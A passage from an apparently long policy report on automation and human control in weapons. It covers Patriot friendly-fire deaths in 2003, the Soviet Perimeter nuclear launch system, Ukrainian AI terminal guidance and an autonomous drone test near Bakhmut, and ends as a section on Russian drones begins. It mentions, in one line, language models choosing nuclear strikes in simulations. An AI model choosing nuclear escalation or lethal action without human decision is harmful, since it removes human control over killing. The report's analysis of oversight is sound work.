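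Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid in central Iraq. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had travelled with the Patriot battalion, the screens of one of its batteries, Echo, showed an enemy ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The battalion's command centre confirmed the track, and with seconds left an officer there ordered Echo to make its launchers ready.

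Hawley reports that the officer only wanted the battery to prepare. But Echo was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had a track that met the firing criteria, so the computer launched as soon as a launcher became available. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire. The officer either did not know Echo's mode or forgot it under pressure.

Two missiles left the launchers before anyone could check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. One sheared off White's cockpit and killed him. The crew's radar showed that they had destroyed the supposed missile, and at first they celebrated.

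Accounts of the error differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. Hawley believes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found White's aircraft nearby. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account that the order was to make the launchers ready. Central Command may have called it a launch order because a launch followed. The evidence may never settle the matter, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

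Central Command also found that the matching reports had made operators more confident. Such agreement is weak evidence if the same interference or software can cause errors in several radars at once.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screens also showed the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, according to Riggs, but its officers took time to examine the flight data and held their fire. The next day Echo's display showed 15 missiles at once. Its crew had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, so they did nothing.

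The officer had the authority to order a launch, so the release that killed White was not unauthorised, but on Hawley's account nobody had decided to launch. The case therefore does not fit neatly into either of the two risks this subject raises. A standby setting is a safeguard only if the people who lift it understand that they are giving permission to fire.

### What the inquiries found and what changed

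The Defense Science Board identified three main problems. Encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery largely isolated. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator oversight and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

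The British inquiry faulted the broad target profile, the rules of engagement, crew training, airspace planning and the Tornado's IFF. It made 12 recommendations, including research into how the IFF could fail. The commander who reviewed them added an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

The Army had also received warnings. According to an internal report that Riggs describes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told units in Kuwait. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

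The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the quickest change. After White's death, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles either, so the slower procedure was never tested against one.

The Army later added checks before an engagement and trained crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2016 it was testing new Patriot software intended partly to improve identification, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

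### The South African gun accident of 2007

In October 2007 an Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early press reports suggested that software might be at fault, because a computer can aim this type of gun automatically. The official inquiry blamed an undetected mechanical failure, although a South African defence contractor had publicly doubted that the cause could be purely mechanical.

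If the inquiry was right, the gun did not match anyone to a target profile, so the accident is poor evidence about autonomous target selection. It is better evidence that a weapon can fire without an order and people beside it may have no time to stop it. When Patriot made errors, its crews had at least a few seconds in which a check could have helped.

### Automation bias

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It can lead people to miss something because the system gave no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

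Both errors appear in experiments. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Many students with the aid also followed wrong advice that their instruments contradicted. In a more recent experiment on medical diagnosis, accurate AI advice modestly improved clinicians' accuracy, while biased advice reduced it by about three times as much. When the biased advice came with an explanation, accuracy was still 9.1 percentage points below the baseline.

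Patriot crews' training seems to have encouraged the same habit seen in students and clinicians. Kahn and colleagues describe rote drills and a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system, which Patriot's reputation from 1991 reinforced. They also cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Patriot crews may have done the same when they trusted a system known for stopping Scuds to recognise a friendly aircraft.

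Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew saw a hostile symbol, got no IFF reply and had no link to the wider air picture. A more sceptical crew would have had reason to examine the flight data more closely, but with a minute to decide, it might still have fired.

Distrusting the computer is also risky. The Navy trained Aegis crews to rely more on their own judgment, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown that it was civilian and climbing.

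### Does human supervision make automatic fire safe?

In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were friendly fire, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so errors were rare per observation. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight successful and one probably successful. None of those missiles killed anyone in the coalition. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that six more missiles were not engaged because of where they were going to land.

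The argument for automatic fire is that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten, according to the MIT slides. On those figures, even a sizeable risk of error could be worth accepting. But thousands of deaths was a worst case, and although commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, Iraq used none. The board's public summary also does not give the mode used for each interception, so it cannot show how many of the nine missiles would have got through if a person had approved every shot.

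Reserving automatic fire for ballistic missiles and requiring approval against aircraft is an obvious compromise, but it still leaves pilots at risk. Hawley accepts that mass missile attacks call for a high degree of automation, and his early work found the automatic mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft. Yet Echo's automatic setting was for ballistic missiles, and Echo still killed White because the computer had classified a false track as a ballistic missile.

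CNAS argues that supervision limited the damage, though it did not prevent the deaths, because people could stop the batteries once they saw that something was wrong. A Patriot that nobody could switch off might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. The argument is persuasive for repeated errors but less so for the first one. It also depends on the crew recognising the mistake, which Echo's crew did not do at first.

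Hawley's experience made him doubt that people can reliably supervise such a system. A general once described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long quiet periods dull attention, and operators who rarely control an engagement lose the skill to take one over. Hawley argues that with a badly trained crew, the system is fully automated in practice.

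Better training can help with this, but it cannot add a pause that the designers left out. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. This is especially relevant to the counter-drone systems now reaching American forces, because drones can arrive in greater numbers than ballistic missiles and leave crews even less time to consider each target.

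## Perimeter: the Soviet system for launching a nuclear arsenal after the leadership is lost

Echo battery's computer fired because an officer had lifted a lock, apparently without meaning to order a launch. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter so that its leaders could deliberately lift a lock in advance, allowing a launch order to reach the country's nuclear missiles even if the leaders then died or lost contact with their forces. Some Russians called the system Mertvaya Ruka, or "Dead Hand".

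People choose the missiles' targets beforehand, so Perimeter automates only their release, wholly or partly. It is the best-documented design for releasing a whole arsenal without its leaders, but most of the evidence comes from the memories of retired officials, who disagree about whether a person has to make the final decision.

### Why the Soviet Union built it

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) records interviews with senior Soviet officers and weapons officials, conducted around the end of the Cold War. One interviewee, General Andrian Danilevich, had worked on nuclear strategy for the General Staff, the military's highest command body. He said the Soviet military first built safeguards against unauthorized nuclear launches, then took up "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch after an attack.

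Tight central control had made the arsenal depend on a few people and cables. Only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, calculated that the country could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. A rocket forces institute put the figure at 10%. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders also began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond.

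The solution was a command rocket carrying a powerful radio transmitter. It waits in a heavily protected silo and, once launched, broadcasts the launch order from the air, bypassing damaged cables and command posts. The United States had similar rockets, but a person had to launch them.

### From activation to launch

In an ordinary retaliation, satellites and radars report an attack, the supreme commander orders a response, and the General Staff sends out the launch order with the codes that unlock the weapons. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet system would not transmit this order until the warning network had reported an attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the warning signal by hand.

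Perimeter provides another route. The best descriptions of it come from that work and from two Americans who interviewed people involved: Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Together they suggest this sequence:

1. During a crisis, the leadership activates the system and so authorises a retaliatory strike in advance.
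2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, by signs such as light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure.
3. If they detect explosions, the equipment checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff. If it does, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down.
4. If contact is lost, launch authority passes to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
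5. The crew launches the command rockets, which transmit the launch order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. The surviving missiles receive the order and launch.

The accounts differ in some details. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, either the central command centre or a reserve one could send the order if contact with the supreme commander was lost. In Blair's account, the activation message contains part of the unlocking codes, so the bunker cannot send a valid order until the leadership has activated it.

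Perimeter gives its bunker crew the authority to order a launch only when all the conditions are met. These include both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders in Moscow.

The United States dealt with the same problem by "pre-delegation". Blair reports that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. These conditions were much the same as Perimeter's, but commanders had to judge for themselves whether they had been met. Pre-delegation relies less on sensors, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake or against orders.

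Once the bunker crew has sent the order, few people can stop it. Missiles in silos can launch without any action by their own crews, and Blair says truck-mounted missiles would also fire automatically. A handful of officers could therefore release thousands of warheads.

### Testing, service and present status

The Soviet government ordered development of the command rocket on 30 August 1974, according to Missilery.info. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* reports that engineers finished work on it by March 1982 and that the system went on combat duty in January 1985. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry, told Hines that the command missiles were in service no later than the early 1980s, though he may have meant an earlier version.

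Blair reconstructs a full test of Perimeter that took place on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and seemed unremarkable at the time. The test showed that the radio relay worked, but not how a bunker crew would behave after a real attack.

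Perimeter probably still exists. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (c. 2001) described it as a reserve communication channel with newer command rockets, based on the SS-25 missile, that people could launch through the regular procedure for retaliation. Russian Defense Policy reports that Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised it. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that President Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems in general. These sources don't show how much of Perimeter is automatic today.

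### Do officers make the last decision?

Five men with inside knowledge gave accounts of the system.

| Witness | Role | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Ran control systems for the rocket forces | Automatic once leaders switch it on in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Party official for the defence industry | Leaders unblock it, then sensors launch the command rockets |
| Viktor Surikov | Designed the sensor trigger with his staff | The military rejected the trigger |
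| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff strategist | The military considered full automation and rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | Officers in the bunker have to act |

Surikov and Yarynich, the two who worked on the design, both support the account of Perimeter as semi-automatic. Surikov's testimony is especially persuasive because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that two senior officials approved the automatic trigger, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then turned it down and it "was never realized". Strangely, Surikov said Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the automatic system existed.

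Danilevich's account is less consistent. In one interview he first described a rocket that launched after sensors had registered a massive strike, then agreed that someone had to push a button, and later said that the military had dropped the automatic idea. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets, but that it was "not clear" whether it ever fully deployed the automatic trigger. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces states that, by all indications, the automatic version never entered service.

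Korobushin and Kataev may have left the bunker crew out of their descriptions. Blair calls the system "totally automated" apart from a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures". If the crew only carries out procedures, the two versions differ less than they seem to. Thompson points out that the officer in the bunker would have a checklist, and that soldiers are trained to follow checklists. When asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The evidence suggests that officers could refuse to launch, but it does not show that they would feel free to do so.

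### Why the military rejected full automation

In the original plan, the leadership could activate Perimeter at the first warning of an attack and cancel if the warning turned out to be false. If the command station didn't receive an order to stop within a set time, it would launch the command rockets by itself.

Perimeter exists because an attack could cut communications, yet this version needed working communications to deliver the order to cancel a launch. A failed transmitter during a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. In the semi-automatic version, losing contact only passes the decision to officers in the bunker, who can still wait.

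Danilevich gave the same general reason, that automation could cause an accidental nuclear war. He also thought the Soviet Union had safer ways to guarantee retaliation. Mobile missiles and submarines were very hard to destroy, and planners believed a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage.

### Did Perimeter reduce the pressure to launch on warning?

A country that fears losing its missiles or its leaders has a reason to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. This leaves little time to discover a mistake. Korobushin told Hines that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but that the Soviet military considered an attack confirmed only after radar had tracked it, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav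 Petrov, suspected an error and waited for confirmation, but none came.

Perimeter's defenders say that it allowed leaders who received an unclear warning to activate the system and wait instead of launching immediately. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and no launch. If it was real, the Soviet Union could still retaliate after its leaders were dead. Thompson reports that the purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders and generals as much as to deter the Americans. One of Thompson's Soviet sources, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said that it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

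The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that it changed Soviet behaviour. Korobushin described forces built to launch before the enemy's warheads landed, with missiles that could be ready in 60 seconds and a system that could send the order to every launch site in 13 seconds. These preparations continued alongside Perimeter. Perimeter also cannot launch missiles that an attack has destroyed. If a tenth of the arsenal was enough and a tenth would survive, leaders did not need to launch early. If Kalashnikov's 2% was more accurate, a general could still have argued for launching at once, although part of that low figure came from the weak communications that Perimeter was meant to fix.

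### False signals, lost contact and secrecy

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set off the sensors, Korobushin replied that the system was switched off except in a crisis. This removes most of the risk in peacetime, but the remaining risk is concentrated in crises. In a study of Soviet and Russian nuclear incidents, Podvig (2025) notes that false alarms and breaches of command procedure become much more dangerous at such times.

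Contact with the leadership can also fail without an attack, because of a power cut, a fire or a software fault. Requiring evidence of nuclear explosions as well protects against mistaking such a failure for an attack, provided that the two signs are independent. But one accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could both destroy the General Staff's communications and trigger the sensors. The officers in the bunker would then have every sign that Perimeter requires, although no state had attacked. Reserve command posts and sensors spread across the country would make this mistake less likely.

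Perimeter might also escalate a limited attack. Soviet officials publicly threatened to answer even one nuclear weapon with full force, but Danilevich admitted that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. Perimeter is designed for when nobody can hold that meeting. If a small strike happened to kill the leadership, the crew might launch a full retaliation that the leaders would not have ordered.

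Secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent, because an American president who had never heard of it could not take it into account. Thompson gives three reasons the Soviets kept quiet: they were secretive in general, they feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and, most interesting to Thompson, they had also built it to deter themselves. Secrecy did little harm to that last aim, because only Soviet leaders and commanders needed to know about the system. But it also prevented outsiders from checking the safeguards, which they still cannot do.

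### Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to deciding on and carrying out the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements rather than treaties, and Russia joined neither.

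The UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, in its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Many experts fear that false or corrupted data could lead to hasty launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and language models have chosen nuclear strikes in simulations.

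The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations reported that Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state abstained or opposed the resolution, so China must have abstained.

Three of the states that voted against the resolution had made their own pledge in 2022, so opposing it did not necessarily mean supporting automatic launch. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and the states that own the weapons have not accepted this one even as a political commitment.

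The semi-automatic Perimeter would probably satisfy all these commitments, because leaders activate it and officers send the order. A government could even defend the fully automatic version by arguing that a human made the decision when the leadership switched it on. None of the commitments specifies how long before a launch that decision may be made, or what the person making it must know about the attack.

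## Ukraine: from guidance in the last seconds to a test of drones that chose their targets

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because an enemy might cut the link between its leaders and their missiles. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the links between pilots and their drones every day, and both armies have responded by having the drones do part of the pilot's job. Nearly all of this is terminal guidance, in which a person still picks the target and the drone guides itself there in the last seconds. A Ukrainian drone maker says a unit has at least once launched drones that chose their own targets.

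### What jamming does to a piloted drone

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap type of aircraft that hobbyists first used for racing. The pilot steers by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera, so the drone needs one link for commands and another for video. A jammer blocks one or both links with a powerful signal. The pilot then loses sight of the target or control of the drone, which misses or crashes.

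Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by 2024 soldiers had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In July of that year, a Ukrainian official said most FPV units were hitting their targets only 30% to 50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. Because a jammer protects the area around it, the pilot's link to the drone tends to fail as the drone gets close to its target, when the pilot needs it most.

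Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russia also uses networks of drones that relay each other's signals. Ukraine has relied more on software inside the drone, which has the further advantage that a drone flying without a control link does not give away its operator's position.

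### How terminal guidance works

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the technology in general terms in *Smart weapons*, and UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* explains what the operator does. An attack usually goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area. Some drones can find their own way there by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.
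2. The pilot finds a target in the video, sometimes with the help of software that recognises vehicles and people.
3. The pilot marks the target for the camera and the guidance software.
4. The software locks on to the target's image and follows it as the picture changes.
5. The software corrects the drone's course to keep it heading for the target.
6. If the link fails, the drone carries on and attacks.

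The software usually takes over for the last several hundred metres and can lock on to people as well as vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. If jamming cuts the link during that time, nobody can call off the attack.

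In *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says the strike would have been impossible without the software. He says developers trained the system on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If the pilot sets a mark while a car is still 2 or 3 kilometres off, the software adjusts to the car. This is useful when the target is a small shape in a poor picture, but the software then helps determine which object the pilot meant. If two vehicles are close together, it could select the wrong one.

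The gains seem to be large. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use such a drone in a day or less. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module that customers can attach to another maker's drone. The company says the module costs from $150 and increases the hit rate two to five times. That is close to CSIS's estimate, although manufacturers stand to benefit from both figures. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a drone to strike within a reasonable radius, not at an exact point. That may be good enough against a truck in a field, but it is a poor standard when the target is next to a house.

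### How many drones Ukraine makes

Estimates of output vary widely. Besides CSIS, the main sources here are TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026), RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) and Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

| Period | Drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | nearly 2 million | CSIS |
| 2025 | about 4 million, including naval drones | independent analysts, in TechRadar |
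| 2026, plan in January | more than 7 million | deputy defence minister, in RBC-Ukraine |
| 2026, forecast in June | 5–6 million | independent analysts, in TechRadar |
| July 2026 | 10 million a year | President Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |

Zelensky's figure may describe what factories could make at their current rate rather than what they will have made by December. His target is 20 million a year. A deputy defence minister has told NATO lawmakers that reaching it depends on money from allies.

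In October 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry said its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones so far that year as in the same period of 2025, and had received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) overstates this, because receiving almost 3.7 times as many drones is a rise of almost 270%, and the figure measures deliveries to one agency rather than production.

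### Why so few of them stay in store

None of these figures is a stockpile, because units use up most drones quickly. Drone operators reported more than 3 million strike missions between March and 1 October 2026, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). That is about 14,000 a day. If each mission used up one drone, an output of 5 to 6 million a year would barely replace the losses, while 10 million would leave a large surplus. This estimate is rough because some drones drop bombs and return, some missions need several drones, and crews also lose drones on reconnaissance.

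The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI. Because the stock turns over so quickly, nearly all of it could have them within months if factories fitted them to every new drone. Many of these drones would then be software-convertible, provided their processors were powerful enough. Some products are already close to this. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Bumblebee, which a Ukrainian brigade uses, can work with or without a pilot.

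Drone crews also reported nearly 370,000 missions to lay mines. Since the ICRC counts a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, Ukraine has probably released far more autonomous weapons by dropping mines from drones than by launching drones that choose their own targets.

### How many have AI guidance

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of that year's drone output. The share has surely risen since. By August 2026, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones. But Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon that there are no reliable estimates of how many drones carry such systems, and that reports of their use suggest they are a small percentage of the millions deployed.

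In September 2026 the ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the total could still be modest. Part of the rise may also come from more complete record-keeping, if the ministry counts these strikes from entries in Mission Control, the military's system for logging missions. Monthly entries in that system rose more than ninefold over the same nine months as the armed forces adopted it.

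The announcement accompanied a trial by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Seven companies took part, with up to three attempts each. Six hit the vehicle at least twice and earned a recommendation for procurement.

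The trial is good evidence that terminal guidance works against a moving vehicle, but weaker evidence that the software can tell one vehicle from another, because the scenario the ministry describes involves a single target and no civilian traffic. Brave1 lets military units decide when to use the function on a mission, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026).

### The test near Bakhmut

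In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested drones that attacked without a pilot choosing the target. The account comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. According to Shpodareva (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, a Ukrainian unit ran the test and Kokhanovskyi was not there.

Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the drones were ten quadcopters with AI on board. They were sent to search a set area of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a mode called "Terminator" and attack whatever their software recognised. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to fully autonomous control. Afterwards the unit inspected the area with piloted drones and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz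 (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports at least two dead.

Once the drones had switched over, the operators received no video and nobody could have stopped the drones. The only remaining limits were those people had set beforehand: the boundaries of the area, the number of drones and their battery life. The safety of civilians and Ukrainian soldiers therefore depended on how well the unit knew the area at launch. Glavcom's account does not explain why the unit chose that area, or how anyone made sure that no civilians or Ukrainian soldiers were inside.

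The evidence is thin. No video of the attack exists, and the main source is a drone manufacturer who did not see it. The date is also uncertain, because Kokhanovskyi places the test two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's best-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. The inspection could show that people had died, but not easily what had killed them, because the front was full of artillery and piloted drones. McAuliffe adds that reports of preprogramming leave it unclear whether the drones selected their targets. They did if the unit programmed only the area and the types of target, but not if it programmed the positions of particular targets.

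Kokhanovskyi says the technology has not been used more widely because the Ministry of Defence bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. His account does not make clear whether the test went ahead because the ministry approved an exception, because it did not know, or because it had not yet imposed the ban.

It may not have been the only such attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chose them itself and had no radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

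### Ukraine's rule on human decision

The ministry's stated rule is that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, has also said that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons. Tsvok's claim is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's statement, unless he meant weapons in regular production.

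Terminal guidance satisfies the rule because marking the target counts as the pilot's decision, and the pilot does not have to be able to reverse it. A pilot who marks a truck from a kilometre away has met the requirement even if the link fails a second later and a child then climbs into the truck.

The rule is also less precise than it sounds. When CSIS studied the question, Ukraine had no definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, and its military used "autonomous" for almost any uncrewed system. Without a definition, officials could disagree about whether a pilot has selected a target if he marks a group of vehicles and lets the software choose one. Ukrainian forces seem to mostly follow the rule. According to UNIAN's Ukrainian version of a Business Insider interview, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that all the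 systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a large extent".

### The case for dropping the rule

Kokhanovskyi says that officials and defence companies are discussing a possible relaxation. The military argument for it rests partly on jamming. Terminal guidance helps only if the pilot can see the target before the link fails, and as jammers reach further, a drone may lose contact before the pilot has a target to mark. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. Each piloted drone needs a crew, while one person could launch dozens of drones that find their own targets. CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for the Ukrainian military.

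These are serious reasons for a country fighting an invasion, but most of the benefit against jamming comes from guidance that Ukraine already has. If attacks in which a pilot marks the target and the drone locks on to it succeed 70% to 80% of the time, full autonomy can add little to them. It would help most where the pilot cannot get a picture from the drone, though over shorter distances a fibre-optic cable can also solve that problem. Anthony King, a war researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, ethics aside.

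The software endangers civilians because it recognises types of object but not who is using them, and both soldiers and civilians drive cars and motorcycles. The ministry says that Avengers Labs, its platform for training military AI, detects 70% of the enemy equipment in its video streams. This figure does not measure how often the software mistakes something harmless for a target, which is the error that kills civilians. In July 2026, Russian drones launched without a radio link killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

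Soldiers who try to surrender would be in particular danger. The laws of war forbid attacking them, but someone has to notice that they are surrendering. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until the moment of surrender. In that position, the drone's pilot is the only person who can accept a surrender. A drone in the mode Kokhanovskyi describes would attack a soldier with raised hands because it would recognise him only as a soldier.

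Ukrainian troops would be at risk too. Positions on the front change hands, and both armies use some of the same vehicles. Patriot crews could send an identification signal to an approaching aircraft, although this failed in 2003. An infantryman in a trench has no similar way to be identified, so commanders would have to keep their own soldiers out of the search area, and any who got lost and entered it could be attacked.

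It would also be harder to establish who was responsible for a mistake. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone operates out of contact, nobody can verify what it detected, and that prosecutors would struggle to show that the commander intended a particular death.

A limited exception would be easier to defend than ending the rule altogether. Ukraine could allow drones to hunt only tanks, for a few minutes, in an area that civilians have left. That would be closer to the Harpy's narrow search for radars than to the test near Bakhmut, although crew members climbing out of a tank to surrender would still have no way to stop the attack. An exception that let software attack anyone it recognised as a soldier would be much harder to justify, because a soldier can surrender within seconds, and attacking them would then be unlawful.

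## Russian drones launched without a radio link

Ukraine's rule is that a person chooses each target, even if the drone then finishes the attack alone. According to Salon, Russian officials emphasise the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon, or to limit the types of target it can attack, but do not stress that a person must verify each target before a strike. Since late 2025, Ukrainian investigators have recovered Russian attack drones that carry no equipment for contacting an operator, so nobody can steer them or call them back after launch. In July 2026, one such drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

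### What the wreckage of the V2U shows

The V2U is a small winged attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, first spotted it in September 2024 at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Its manufacturer is unclear.

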